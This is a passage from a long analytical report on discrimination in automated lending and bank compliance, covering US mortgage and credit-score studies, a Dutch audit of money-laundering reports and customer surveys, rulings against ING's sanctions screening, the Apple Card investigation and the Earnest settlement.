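This gap is much smaller than The Markup's figures implied. If lenders refuse 5.8% of white applicants and refuse similar Black applicants 80% more often, they refuse about 10.4% of those Black applicants, a gap of 4.6 points. The lenders were therefore largely right about the missing variables, at least on whether they treated similar applicants differently. Bhutta and colleagues conclude that different treatment matters less to refusals than earlier research suggested.

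But when a study compares people with equal credit scores, any unfairness in the scores counts as a legitimate difference in risk. A score may be unfair, for example, because it ignores years of rent payments, as Gillis describes. The same applies to the automated recommendations. The small remaining gap is therefore evidence mostly about disparate treatment by lenders, and doesn't show whether scores and underwriting software have a disparate impact. Application records also leave out people who expected a refusal and never applied.

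### Prices in real loan records

In the American mortgage market, interest rates are easier to analyse than refusals because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, buy mortgages from lenders and bear the losses if borrowers default. In return they charge a fee based on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. Two borrowers in the same fee category therefore pose the same default risk to the lender, so a difference in their rates must have another cause.

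In the 2019 version of *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues found that Black and Latino borrowers paid 7.9 basis points more in interest than comparable borrowers on loans to buy a home and 3.6 more on refinancing. The gap was 40% smaller at online lenders than at lenders that dealt with customers face to face. In the version published in 2022, the gap at online lenders was similar to that at other lenders on mortgages sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller only on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. People still cite the 40% figure, although the later version supports only a much weaker claim.

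Bartlett and colleagues had data on loan prices but not on the software or staff that set them. They suspected that lenders charge more where there is less competition or where customers compare fewer offers. A machine-learning model could find this strategy, but so could an employee using a spreadsheet. Charging more to people who don't shop around is legal in itself, but it can amount to disparate impact if those people are disproportionately Black or Latino.

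A higher interest rate doesn't always mean a more expensive loan, however, because American borrowers can pay an upfront fee, called discount points, to get a lower rate. Bhutta and Hizmo (2021), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, collected rates, points and fees for government-insured loans. Minority borrowers had higher rates but paid fewer points, and the two differences cancelled out. Lenders offered everyone the same combinations of rates and points, and minority borrowers more often chose those with lower upfront costs. This could reflect preference or a lack of savings.

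The audit by Coots and colleagues, which found lower profits on personal loans to men and to Black borrowers, used a different measure, the lender's rate of return on each loan after defaults. If prices reflected risk alone, returns would be about the same for every group, so a higher return on loans to women suggests that women paid too much. Because people who shop around end up with different loans, the researchers also estimated what returns would have been if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer.

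The audit covers applicants from 2021 to 2023 and examines prices, not approvals. Unlike the study by Bartlett and colleagues, it found that women, rather than Black borrowers, were at a disadvantage. This is probably because credit scores can exaggerate women's risk of default, as separate research on borrowers with poor credit has found. A model that used race and sex could reduce the gap, but US law would treat that as disparate treatment.

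### Noisy credit files and better models

*How Costly Is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) compared how well credit scores predict default for different groups of Americans. The scores were about 5% less accurate for minority borrowers than for others and about 10% less accurate for people in the lowest fifth of incomes. Most of the difference arose because these borrowers more often had thin credit files. Little came from the scoring formula, so a separate formula for each group would help only slightly.

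Noise in credit scores mainly hurts good borrowers, as in the earlier example of applicants with thin files. Blattner and Nelson estimated that making scores equally precise for everyone would cut the gaps in mortgage approvals for disadvantaged groups by about half.

The finding also exposes a weakness in tests with altered files. Bowen and colleagues gave both a Black applicant and a white applicant a score of 640, and Chupilkin gave everyone 680. A model can pass such a test by treating equal scores equally, even though real scores are less informative about one group than about the other.

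Better statistical methods can't make up for missing data, and they don't help everyone equally. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared two methods of predicting default on millions of US mortgages. Logistic regression is the traditional method, while a random forest is a machine-learning model that averages many decision trees and can find more complicated patterns. The random forest was more accurate overall, but it lowered the predicted risk of about 65% of white and Asian borrowers and only about half of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

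The researchers found that most of the change came from the random forest's greater flexibility, which let it distinguish more finely between borrowers who had previously looked alike. Little of it came from the model using the other inputs to predict borrowers' race. Some borrowers turned out to be safer than their old scores suggested and others riskier, and Black and Hispanic borrowers were more often among the riskier.

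Fuster and colleagues then simulated a market in which lenders compete using each model. With the random forest, slightly more people could borrow, and acceptance rates differed slightly less between groups. But interest rates differed more, both between groups and within them. These results are simulated, and the default data came only from people who had received a loan.

### Automated lenders and loan officers

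The newest records suggest a similar pattern. According to *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, minority applicants have less access to loans than otherwise identical white applicants, even when the same loan officer at the same bank handles both. The two groups' loans cost nearly the same. Where lenders use automated underwriting, the gap in access is smaller and the gap in cost is slightly larger.

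Automation therefore seems to have narrowed the gaps in who gets a mortgage. Similarly, the 2019 version of the study by Bartlett and colleagues found no discrimination in approvals at online lenders. The evidence on prices is mixed. Gaps at online lenders were similar to or smaller than those elsewhere, but Fuster and colleagues' simulation and the newest records suggest slightly wider gaps. The records can't prove that automation caused these differences, because lenders choose which applications to automate and customers choose where to apply.

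Bowen and colleagues compared the rates GPT-4 Turbo proposed for 1,000 mortgages with the rates set by human-run lenders on the same loans. Lenders had granted the mortgages in 2022, and the borrowers' credit scores and later repayments were known. Allowing for credit scores and debt, GPT-4 Turbo proposed rates 43 basis points higher for Black borrowers than for white borrowers when given their race, and about 6 higher without it, which could be chance. The lenders' own rates were about 3 basis points higher for Black borrowers, also possibly by chance. Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments about equally often, so differences in repayment didn't justify the extra 43 points.

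The sample was too small to show that the lenders were fair. Their gap of 3 basis points has a margin of error of about 14, so a gap as large as the one Bartlett and colleagues found could easily exist. The margin on late payments is also wide. But GPT-4 Turbo clearly reacted to race far more strongly than the lenders did.

Real lenders and language models also differ in the reasons they give for refusals. Agarwal and colleagues cite an analysis of confidential records from 2018 to 2021, in which lenders cited inadequate collateral less often when refusing applicants of colour than when refusing comparable white applicants. Several of the models cited it more often when refusing applicants from minority neighbourhoods. Both lenders and models gave "other" as the reason more often, lenders for applicants of colour and models for minority neighbourhoods. The comparison is loose, because the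 lenders' records concern the applicant's own race, while the models had information only about the neighbourhood's racial makeup.

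## Audit and survey evidence on money-laundering checks

Outsiders can't study money-laundering checks the way they study American mortgages, because banks' reports to the authorities are secret. The most direct evidence comes from the Netherlands. For its 2026 audit, the Algemene Rekenkamer accessed the financial intelligence unit's database and also asked customers about their banks. The Dutch finance ministry has twice commissioned a survey of people who felt that a bank had discriminated against them. Neither source shows what the banks' software did, so the findings reflect the combined effect of learned models, fixed rules and staff.

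### Surnames in the banks' reports

The database is a state secret, so the auditors read reports at the intelligence unit's offices and took away only anonymised details. They selected 1,015 reports that eight banks had filed in 2023, with more from the larger banks. Dutch banks must report some transactions because they meet a fixed criterion, such as an amount above a set limit. The auditors wanted to study the transactions that banks report because they themselves judge them unusual.

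About 56% of the 1,015 reports in the sample concerned suspected money laundering and 36% concerned fraud. The Netherlands Court of Audit looked at the surnames in 217 of the laundering reports and found that 134 (61.8%) were foreign-sounding. Its English summary gives 61.8% as the share of all the reported transactions it examined, but the full report shows that the figure is based only on those 217, fewer than half of the roughly 570 laundering reports in the sample. If the 217 were selected at random, the margin of error would be about 6.5 percentage points, so the true share would very probably still be above half.

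The audit's appendix on methods doesn't explain how the auditors decided which surnames sounded foreign. Any such judgement misclassifies some people, since many Dutch people with roots in Suriname have Dutch surnames, while a family that came from France three centuries ago may still have a French one. The foreign-sounding names in the reports mostly suggested origins in the Middle East and Eastern Europe.

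The auditors compared the 61.8% with the number of people in the Netherlands who have a migration background, and concluded that banks disproportionately report people with foreign-sounding surnames. But a migration background isn't the same as a foreign-sounding surname, and the banks' own customers would be a better comparison group than the whole population. If 30% of the banks' customers had foreign-sounding surnames, the banks reported them 3.8 times as often as other customers (61.8/30 divided by 38.2/70). If 40% did, the ratio was 2.4.

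The share of foreign-sounding names was higher in reports about people working in health and social care, prostitution, car dealing, transport, trade and gambling. It was lower in some others, such as cryptocurrency trading. These differences may reflect who works in those sectors more than how the banks behave. Testing this would require comparing the reports with each sector's workforce.

The auditors offered two innocent explanations for the overrepresentation. Labour exploitation often involves migrants from particular countries, so reports about it will contain more foreign names, sometimes those of the victims. Banks must also apply sanctions and examine payments involving high-risk countries more closely. The auditors accepted that these duties explain part of the pattern, but could not establish whether they explain all of it because they do not know what criteria the banks use.

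One fictional report, modelled on real ones, shows how such a case can arise. A woman received €153 from relatives in 14 small payments. She told the bank that the money was for her sister's operation in Iraq, but the bank saw no transfers to Iraq. She sent no documents and eventually stopped answering. The bank closed her account and reported all the payments together. The amount was trivial, and the bank reported it because her explanation was unverified and she had stopped replying. If she had said that the money was for a birthday present, the bank might well have stopped asking.

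### More laundering or more needless reports

The surname figure can't show whether banks report innocent people with foreign-sounding names too often or whether laundering is more common among people with such names. Suppose banks with a million customers report 10,000 of them for laundering, in the proportions the auditors found, and 30% of the customers have foreign-sounding surnames. Assume for now that the banks report every launderer.

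| | Other surnames | Foreign-sounding surnames |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 700,000 | 300,000 |
| Customers reported | 3,820 | 6,180 |
| **If half the reports are correct in both groups** | | |
| Launderers reported | 1,910 | 3,090 |
| Innocent customers reported | 1,910 | 3,090 |
| **If laundering is equally common in both groups** | | |
| Launderers reported | 1,910 | 819 |
| Innocent customers reported | 1,910 | 5,361 |

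The auditors could see only the equivalent of the second row, which is the same in both cases. In the first case, laundering is 3.8 times as common among people with foreign-sounding surnames. In the second, it is equally common in both groups and the banks are far too suspicious of people with foreign-sounding surnames. Both cases assume that banks catch every launderer. If they don't, a third possibility is that laundering is equally common in both groups, at about 1%, and the banks overlook 5,300 launderers with other surnames.

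In all three cases, innocent people with foreign-sounding surnames are worse off than other innocent customers. Even in the first, the banks report them 3.8 times as often, for the reason shown in Chouldechova's formula. But the remedy in the second case is to report fewer people, and in the third it is to look more closely at customers the bank now ignores.

Telling the cases apart would require knowing how many reports were correct. The closest available measure is how many reports the intelligence unit declares suspicious and passes on. In 2020 the unit received 722,247 reports from banks and other institutions, and the number it declared suspicious that year equaled 14% of that total. In 2024 it received almost 3.5 million, and the figure was 3%. The unit lacks the staff to examine every report and keeps no record of which ones its analysts have looked at, so an undeclared report may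 be harmless or may not have been read.

The unit's decisions are also a poor measure of the banks' accuracy because of how it picks reports. Software continuously compares incoming reports with investigative agencies' files, and the unit almost automatically declares a matching report suspicious. Analysts then search the remaining reports on priority themes and choose which results to pursue, using professional judgement without a manual. The matching finds only people whom investigators already know, so if the police pay more attention to one group, more reports about that group will be declared suspicious, however well or badly the banks chose them.

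The auditors saw no sign that the unit itself discriminates, but they urged it to analyse its data with more modern techniques and rank reports by importance. A ranking model trained on the unit's past declarations would learn the investigators' existing interests along with any real signs of laundering.

Some reports contain too little information for anyone to judge them. The auditors scored the non-fraud reports from 1 to 6, partly on whether the bank had explained why it looked at the customer and why it reported them. Three of the five larger banks averaged 4.8 or 4.9, and the other two averaged 3.8 and 2.7. Banks sometimes filed many reports in a short burst, often on a single day. At one large bank, these reports scored considerably lower than the rest, mainly because staff had used standard phrases without any details. The auditors saw signs that deadlines in DNB's repair programmes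 caused the bursts. A customer may therefore be in the database partly because a bank had to clear its backlog by the end of the quarter.

The auditors nevertheless spoke of "indications of discrimination", meaning a difference in treatment for which they found no plausible explanation or justification. Their legal reasoning doesn't depend on knowing the true rate of laundering in each group. Checks that burden one group more could be justified if they demonstrably worked and followed real risks. But neither the ministers nor DNB has evaluated the results, so nobody has shown that the checks work, and part of the justification is missing. The auditors didn't look inside the banks and may have missed an explanation that exists there, but the banks and the government would have to supply it.

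### Restaurants, churches and mosques

The auditors also asked three groups of customers about their experiences between 2020 and mid-2024. They included hospitality businesses because the sector handles a lot of cash, which raises the risk of laundering. They approached owners directly and spoke to 149. About 70% had not noticed any checks by their bank. The others had almost always received only a request for information, and the bank accepted a short spoken explanation. Nearly half of these requests followed a cash deposit.

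A few customers had more difficulty. The auditors give the example of a business owner with a branch in Turkey who has been with the same bank for more than 20 years. The bank keeps asking about his payments to Turkey, and some of its questions are about transactions he can no longer document.

For religious institutions, the auditors relied on interviews with umbrella organisations, because too few congregations answered the questionnaire. All of them had faced intrusive checks at some point. In one of the auditors' fictional cases, which draw on what they heard, a bank tells a Protestant church that has been a customer for over 20 years that it no longer wants churches as customers. For Catholic and Protestant churches, most of the intrusive checks were in the past, and they now mostly get questions when their board changes.

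Mosques still get frequent questions about where their money comes from and what it is for, and they resent having to explain their Ramadan collections every year. Churches founded by migrants struggle to open accounts at all. In another of the fictional cases, a church with roots in Venezuela needs a year and a half to get an account and pays for everything in cash until then.

Catholic and Protestant churches have largely moved away from cash collections, but this explains only part of the difference. Banks also questioned mosques about payments that had nothing to do with cash or foreign countries, which the auditors regard as a further indication of discrimination. The hospitality interviews strengthen the case a little, because restaurants get fewer questions than one would expect if banks simply followed the risk of cash.

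The auditors had no bank files against which to check the umbrella organisations' accounts of how their members were treated. People who have had trouble with their bank are more likely to take part in such research, while real launderers stay away. Self-selection was weaker among hospitality owners because the auditors sought them out, so the contrast between restaurants and mosques may partly reflect how the auditors found each group.

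The checks can also cause the behaviour that banks treat as suspicious. A memo that reached the finance ministry in 2022 describes a bank that didn't believe a mosque could collect so much money after one prayer. The mosque's board invited the bank to come and watch, but the bank declined. The mosque couldn't deposit the money, so it kept it on its premises. KPMG's *Onderzoek naar ervaren discriminatie van burgers bij de dienstverlening* (2024), the ministry's first survey report, describes how religious foundations and charities that can't open an account also end up holding cash, which the anti-money-laundering rules treat as a warning sign. A migrant church told the researchers that it got an account after following advice to put native Dutch people on its board on paper.

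The finance and justice ministers replied to the audit in February 2026. They agreed that the approach to money laundering had not worked well in recent years, called discrimination unacceptable and pointed to a reform plan they had published in May 2025. The auditors answered that these ambitions were not new, because the government had produced three such plans since 2019. In 2024 the finance minister had announced 11 actions against discrimination in banking, and three were complete by September 2025.

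The auditors also noted that the only group of affected customers the plans name is politically exposed persons, a few thousand people whom the auditors describe as vocal and influential. The plans don't mention mosques or migrant churches.

### The finance ministry's surveys

The ministry commissioned its surveys after Muslim organisations and the national coordinator against discrimination and racism raised concerns. The surveys measure "experienced discrimination", a person's belief that they were treated unfairly because of negative attitudes to a group they belong to. KPMG gives the example of someone who feels discriminated against when a bank refuses them a loan, although the reason was poor creditworthiness. Conversely, a customer whom a model scores unfairly may never suspect it.

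KPMG and the research firm I&O Research ran the first survey, which 4,710 people completed. Hollander and van Werkhooven repeated it in April 2025 with 4,643 people, most of them members of a standing survey panel (*Ervaren discriminatie bij dienstverlening door banken en betaalinstellingen*, 2025). Slightly more than half had been in contact with a bank or payment firm in the previous two years, and the figures below cover only those people.

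| Migration background | Experienced discrimination, 2024 | 2025 | Including people who were unsure, 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.5% | 4.9% | 9.7% | 7.4% |
| None | 4% | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| European | 7% | 6% | 11% | 9% |
| Non-European | 14% | 9% | 21% | 16% |

The overall fall from 6.5% to 4.9% is statistically significant. Among people of non-European background, the fall came entirely from those who were certain they had experienced discrimination, while the share who were unsure rose slightly, from 6% to 7%. The minister said it was too early to speak of trends. The ministry plans to keep repeating the survey until 2027.

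The original 2024 report put the share among people of non-Western background at 32%, including those who were unsure. Hollander and van Werkhooven recalculated the 2024 results because the first team had weighted the answers differently, and got 24%. They then switched to Statistics Netherlands' new categories, which sort people into European and non-European background, and got the 21% in the table. Most of the drop from the original 32% to the 16% for 2025 therefore comes from the change of method. Under the old categories, the comparable fall was from 24% to 19%.

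A statistical analysis of the 2025 answers linked experienced discrimination to migration background and, more weakly, to younger age. Sex, education and income made no significant difference once the researchers allowed for the other characteristics. The results by age need some caution because the published table shows 3% or 4% for every age group, which can't average out to 4.9%.

### What the surveys measure

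The surveys cover all dealings with banks, so the 4.9% figure isn't a measure of money-laundering checks. In 2025, 201 people said they had experienced discrimination or thought they might have. Of these, 20% had been applying for or changing a mortgage, 16% opening or closing an account, and 13% answering the bank's questions about a payment. Several complained that a bank had refused them a loan because they were close to retirement. When asked what had played a role, 45% named their age, 45% their finances and 39% their migration background or nationality. Among those of non-European background, 64% named their background.

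Excessive checking was still the most common complaint, at 29% of the 201, and people who blamed their migration background mentioned it more often than others did. One Indian national thought the money-laundering checks on a mortgage application were somewhat discriminatory because so many questions seemed irrelevant. A school caterer's wife said the bank had threatened to close the couple's account unless they explained in detail the cash that pupils paid for lunch. In the 2024 survey, a man said that after the invasion of Ukraine his Russian wife had to answer several questions a day, including one about her relationship with the supermarket.

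Some of these questions may follow from the rules on sanctions and high-risk countries, which KPMG suggests could partly explain why people of non-Western background and Russian nationals report more discrimination. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Minister van Financiën* (2024), the letter that accompanied the first survey to Parliament, banks also sometimes asked how long a customer had lived in the Netherlands and in which neighbourhood, though no law requires these questions.

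The surveys provide little evidence on closed accounts. Of the 201 affected people in the 2025 survey, 5% (about ten people) said that the bank had closed, blocked or frozen their account, and 3% (about six) said that it had refused to open one. Refusals of any service rose from 7% to 16% of those affected between the two surveys, but the later figure is only about 32 people and includes refused loans.

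Mosques and churches barely appear in these figures. Three-quarters of the people affected had dealt with the bank on their own behalf, and only 8% for business. KPMG found that few people blamed religion, but those who did were relatively likely to have contacted the bank on behalf of a foundation, association or charity. A survey of private individuals will therefore miss much of what mosque boards told the auditors.

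### Why banks receive so few complaints

The Dutch Banking Association, however, asked its members about discrimination and reported in early 2024 that they generally didn't recognise the accusations and hardly ever received complaints about it.

The minister was struck by the gap between the two accounts. He found it hard to draw conclusions from the association's study because the banks had assessed themselves. He suggested that customers might be afraid to complain, perhaps because of earlier scandals in which Dutch institutions had discriminated while carrying out legal duties.

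The 2025 survey supports part of this. Only 15% of the 201 people affected had complained to the bank, and 7% had gone to another organisation, while half had talked about it with family or friends. But fear seems to have been a minor reason. Among those who hadn't gone to an official body, 33% thought that it wouldn't help, 29% didn't consider the matter important enough and 28% found it too much trouble. Only 5% were afraid of the consequences. (People who were very afraid might also have avoided the survey.)

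People's failure to complain can't explain the whole gap, however. The Netherlands has about 14.5 million adults. If 55% of them had contact with a bank, 7.4% of those experienced or suspected discrimination, and 15% of that group complained to the bank, the banks should have received about 90,000 complaints in two years. This estimate is rough because it rests on about 30 people who said they had complained, but even a tenth of that number would be difficult to describe as hardly any.

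How banks classify complaints is probably part of the explanation. According to DNB's *Integriteitstoezicht in Beeld 2026* (2026), most banks defined discrimination too narrowly when DNB first examined their anti-discrimination measures in 2024, though this has clearly improved since. The minister's letter adds that banks mainly understood discrimination as exclusion. A bank with that definition would probably classify a complaint about rude or repeated questions as poor service. Some customers may also count an angry phone call as a complaint when the employee didn't write it down.

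Surveys, complaints and reports to the intelligence unit also concern largely different people. If a bank asks Awa, the nurse from Rotterdam, three times about the €100 she sends her mother, she may feel discriminated against. But if the bank accepts her answers, she will not appear in the intelligence unit's database, and she is unlikely to complain. Another customer may be in the database without knowing it, because the law forbids the bank to tell him, so he can't mention the report in a survey or complain about it. Experienced discrimination could therefore fall, as it did in 2025, even if banks go on reporting just as many people with foreign-sounding surnames. This could happen, for instance, if banks ask their questions more politely.

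Every year DNB asks banks how many account applications they refuse, which gives it figures that don't depend on what customers notice. The auditors found that about a quarter of applications in 2024 were refused or never completed, and traced the rise in unfinished applications to particular banks' repair programmes. DNB had used these data mainly to rate the banks' risks and had not followed the trends. The figures would help measure bias only if banks also broke them down by group, for example by customers' nationality.

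## Rulings, investigations and settlements

Investigators can ask a bank why it stopped a particular payment, which customer surveys can't establish. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the public body that rules on complaints about equal treatment, asked ING to explain its treatment of two customers and concluded in July 2024 that the bank had discriminated against both.

### ING and the €100 transfer

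In September 2022 Jalal Et-Talabi moved €100 between his own accounts. The payment related to a loan to his brother, so he put his brother's name, Abdelhamid, in the description. According to NL Times' *Customers sue ING Bank, allege racial profiling in anti-terror screening*, ING wrote to him a week later, citing the anti-money-laundering act and mainly asking who Abdelhamid was. According to the Institute's press release, reproduced in PONT Data&Privacy's *ING discriminates against two customers by blocking and verifying payments* (2024), ING also blocked the payment and asked for the brother's full name, address and date of birth. Et-Talabi phoned to ask why and got no real answer. ING blocked a later transfer for the same reason, and he eventually sent the details.

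The second customer, Anne Busser-Mohamed, mentioned her husband's name in several payments. Each time, ING stopped the payment and asked for his details, although its policy was to ask only once about the same person. ING acknowledged her complaint but never responded to its substance.

The Institute examined the stops as sanctions screening, and the ban on giving money to people on sanctions lists applies to small amounts too. Some press coverage obscured this. Dutch News' *ING carried out extra checks on clients with foreign names* (2024) explained that banks must check transfers above €15,000 for links to money laundering or terrorism, which makes a check on a €100 transfer look like an obvious mistake.

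ING's software searched payments for parts of names on the European sanctions lists, allowing for typing errors. An employee then decided whether to block the payment and question the customer. The Digital Freedom Fund, a charity that granted €40,000 for the litigation, calls this automated decision-making on its web page *Discrimination against Muslims caused by algorithm use by banks*. The Institute's account describes a process that was only partly automated, in which text matching raised the alert and a person made the decision.

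Abdelhamid wasn't a party to the payment, so ING didn't have his birth date for the employee to compare with the list. ING saw asking Et-Talabi as the only way to clear the match.

### Indirect distinction and the burden of proof

The Institute found no direct discrimination, because ING didn't select payments for containing foreign names. It did find an indirect distinction on grounds of race, which in Dutch equal-treatment law includes ethnic origin. The great majority of people on the sanctions lists have names that don't sound Dutch, so a search for similar names stops people of non-Dutch origin more often. The Institute could infer this from how the lists and the search work, without statistics on ING's customers.

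An indirect distinction is lawful if the bank has a legitimate aim and uses a method that serves the aim, is necessary and doesn't do disproportionate harm. Keeping listed people out of the payment system was clearly a legitimate aim. ING could not produce figures on how many payments it had rightly stopped, but the Institute accepted that screening generally serves this aim. Van Praag (2024), a law professor and practising lawyer, comments on the rulings in *Sanctiecontroles* and finds it strange to accept that a method works when the bank using it can't show this.

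The Institute ruled against ING because the bank had to prove that its screening was necessary and proportionate, and had not done so. The customer had proposed a milder method, in which ING would question people only if further information made a match with a listed person more likely. ING replied that it almost never has such information about people who aren't its customers, and that it must screen widely because supervisors would penalise it severely for letting a single payment through. The Institute found ING's reluctance to take that risk understandable, given the strict supervision.

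Nobody disputed that ING's method led to many wrongful blocks, mostly for account holders of non-Dutch origin. ING had not convinced the Institute that it gave their interests enough weight. ING's communication counted heavily against it, because Et-Talabi had waited a long time for an explanation and for his money. The Institute also treated payments as essential to taking part in society, which made each wrongful block more serious.

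The Institute did not identify a milder method that would have worked, and it never rejected ING's reason for not using the one the customer proposed. It found the method disproportionate as ING used it, with repeated questions, no explanations and slow release of the money. The rulings could therefore mean that banks must abandon the method or only that they must apply it better. The Public Interest Litigation Project, which supported the complainants, thinks every Dutch financial institution with a similar screening method must stop using it immediately. ING told reporters that it would improve customers' experience, for instance by explaining more clearly why it asks questions.

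Both readings have some support. The Institute emphasized the number of wrongful blocks, which suggests that ING couldn't comply just by writing better letters while stopping as many payments. But the Institute didn't tell ING what similarity threshold to use or which payments to leave alone.

In February 2023 the Institute had reached the opposite conclusion in a comparable case. Van Praag thinks it has since changed its mind. He gives the earlier ruling less weight because a single member decided it, while the Institute treated the two 2024 complaints as key cases.

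The third complaint was still pending when the Institute announced its decisions. The Digital Freedom Fund lists the litigation as won, but the result it describes is the two rulings of 25 July 2024. One of the three complainants had refused to cooperate with ING's questions, and according to their lawyer, Jelle Klaas, the bank threatened to close the account. Klaas compared ING's method to looking for Willem Holleeder, a notorious Dutch criminal, by asking about every payment that mentions a Willem.

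### Who is to blame, the bank or the rules?

Van Praag mainly criticises the Dutch government. Under the finance ministry's sanctions guidance, banks may accept almost no remaining risk. The highest Dutch court for business regulation ruled in 2021 that institutions may design their own checks according to risk, but must keep the chance of a payment reaching a person on a sanctions list minimal. Van Praag argues that a bank following these rules will inevitably question many innocent customers, and that the government then criticises it for discriminating.

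He argues that EU law doesn't require such strictness. The EU's regulation on sanctions over Ukraine exempts from liability anyone who didn't know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaking it. EU rules on instant payments require banks to screen their own customers every day but don't require them to check the payee of each payment. He also questions checks on payment descriptions, because a person trying to evade sanctions has no reason to write the listed person's name there, and checks on payments between EU banks, because each bank has already screened its own customers. Both banks had done so in Et-Talabi's case, and Erasmus School of Law's *Disproportionate checks for people with foreign names* notes that both accounts were in his name.

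Van Praag thinks banks should check payees only where there is a real risk, and accepts that a small payment to a listed person would occasionally get through. A government that considers any such payment unacceptable will reject this, but it would need a justification other than results for the burden on people like Et-Talabi, because ING had no results to show.

The Institute has since acknowledged part of the difficulty in its response to a draft law, College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Implementatiewet ter voorkoming van witwassen en terrorismefinanciering* (2025). It wrote that banks can't assess on their own whether their risk criteria are suitable without information about the effects of their selections. This creates a problem for the burden of proof in money-laundering cases, because the law requires the bank to provide evidence that only investigators and the financial intelligence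 unit hold. Banks have a weaker excuse in sanctions cases, because an employee checks whether each matched person is on the list, so the bank could count its own correct and mistaken stops.

### ING's apology

ING (2025) wrote to its Dutch customers in May 2025 about an internal assessment it did after the finance ministry and DNB published their 2024 reports on discrimination by banks. The assessment found that customers had experienced discrimination mainly over ethnic background or nationality, and less often over sex, sexual orientation or age. Most of it happened during legally required checks, such as those for money laundering and terrorist financing.

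Peter Jacobs, the chief executive of ING Netherlands, wrote in a letter that the fault often lay in how the bank carried out the legal requirements, not in the requirements themselves. ING had earlier argued to the Institute that strict supervision left it no lighter method, and Van Praag's diagnosis also differed from Jacobs's. The letter and ING's defence are partly compatible, because the letter mostly concerns money-laundering checks, where banks have more discretion than they do with a sanctions list.

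Jacobs apologised that the bank had asked questions it already had the answers to, had failed to explain them, had ignored customs such as the use of cash on religious holidays, and had used a distrustful tone. ING promised to make better use of its data so that it would ask fewer questions. It set up a team for religious institutions, talked to mosques and migrant churches, and began phoning customers who reported discrimination.

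These measures address complaints from mosque boards and survey respondents, and some would also have helped Busser-Mohamed, whom ING asked for the same details several times. But they mostly concern what happens after an alert, so a bank could carry out all of them and still stop the same payments. The letter contains no figures and no commitment on name matching or alert thresholds, and Jacobs didn't mention the Institute's rulings.

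DNB extended its 2025 review of banks' measures against discrimination to include their compliance with sanctions law. In a progress letter of October 2026, reproduced in 1848's *Voortgang aanpak ervaren discriminatie banken* (2026), the finance minister told Parliament that banks were actively tackling discrimination but still had some way to go in putting the plans into practice. The share of people who felt discriminated against by banks fell to 4.1% in 2026, according to Drimble's *Klanten ervaren minder discriminatie bij banken* (2026), but a national survey can't show whether ING's changes contributed.

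### The Apple Card investigation

Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued Apple's credit card, faced an accusation of sex bias in November 2019. The programmer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the higher credit score. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak said his limit was 10 times his wife's. New York's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, opened an investigation within days.

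People applied for the card on their phones, and software approved or rejected them and set their credit limits. Heinemeier Hansson complained that customer-service staff blamed the algorithm and couldn't explain the result. Goldman replied that its credit decisions did not consider sex.

The New York State Department of Financial Services published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in March 2021. It had examined the records of Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, interviewed people who complained, and analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York. It found that men and women with similar credit characteristics generally got similar results. Goldman could also give reasons for the decisions people had complained about, such as credit scores, debts, income and missed payments. The Department found neither disparate treatment nor disparate impact, but it criticised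 poor customer service and a lack of transparency.

It also addressed the assumption behind many of the complaints, that spouses who share their finances should get the same credit limit. Lenders assess each applicant's own credit history. A wife who has used a card on her husband's account for 15 years may be only an authorised user, who can spend on the card but isn't responsible for the debt, so her own history may be short.

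Goldman had already offered in November 2019 to reconsider limits that customers thought were too low. In 2021 Apple introduced accounts that two partners could own together, with both building a credit history. This addressed the cause of the couples' different limits more directly than any change to the scoring formula would have.

Critics objected that the legal test was too narrow. Will Knight had already raised the problem of proxies for sex in *Wired* in 2019. After the report came out, Liz O'Sullivan, who ran a company that audits AI, argued in *TechCrunch* that the case showed that anti-discrimination law lagged behind research on how to measure fairness.

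Comparing similar applicants can miss a gap between men's and women's average credit limits. In an invented example, a lender gives a $20,000 limit to everyone with a long credit history and a $2,000 limit to everyone with a short one. If 10% of men and 30% of women have short histories, the average limit is $18,200 for men and $14,600 for women, about 20% lower. The comparison shows no gap because men and women with the same length of history get the same limit.

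The lower average doesn't prove discrimination, because the lender may have good reason to consider the length of a person's history. To find out, an investigator would have to build models that rely less on that length and see whether any predicts default about as well with a smaller gap. This search for a less discriminatory alternative requires much more than comparing the outcomes of similar people.

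A second, less important weakness is that a test of this kind has to infer applicants' sex, typically from first names, because US rules generally prevent card issuers from recording it. Wrong guesses mix the groups and make any gap look smaller. If there are equal numbers of men and women and 5% of the guesses are wrong in each direction, the measured gap is 90% of the true one. An error of that size could hide a small gap, but not the tenfold and twentyfold differences that started the investigation.

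### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company that used AI models to assess applicants. She alleged that Earnest had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the models from discriminating or tested them for disparate impact.

The central input was the cohort default rate, which Earnest's model used to help assess loan applicants. The rate, which the US government publishes for each college, is the share of former students who default on federal loans within about three years of starting to repay them. According to the attorney general, using the rate made Black and Hispanic applicants less likely to be approved than white applicants and gave them worse terms.

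An applicant can't improve her college's default rate by paying her own bills on time, because it measures how other former students repaid their loans. If Black and Hispanic students more often attend colleges with high default rates, the rate is a proxy for race. It may also help predict repayment, so the legal dispute is over whether it improves predictions enough to justify the burden on Black and Hispanic applicants.

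The attorney general also objected to a fixed rule that automatically refused applicants because of their immigration status, which she said risked discriminating by national origin. The rule was not learned from data, and a single line of code could remove it. She also alleged that Earnest had trained models on its staff's arbitrary, discretionary decisions. Such training would carry past human judgements into the software, as the Norwegian insurer's labels did. She said Earnest had also sent some applicants inaccurate reasons for refusing them.

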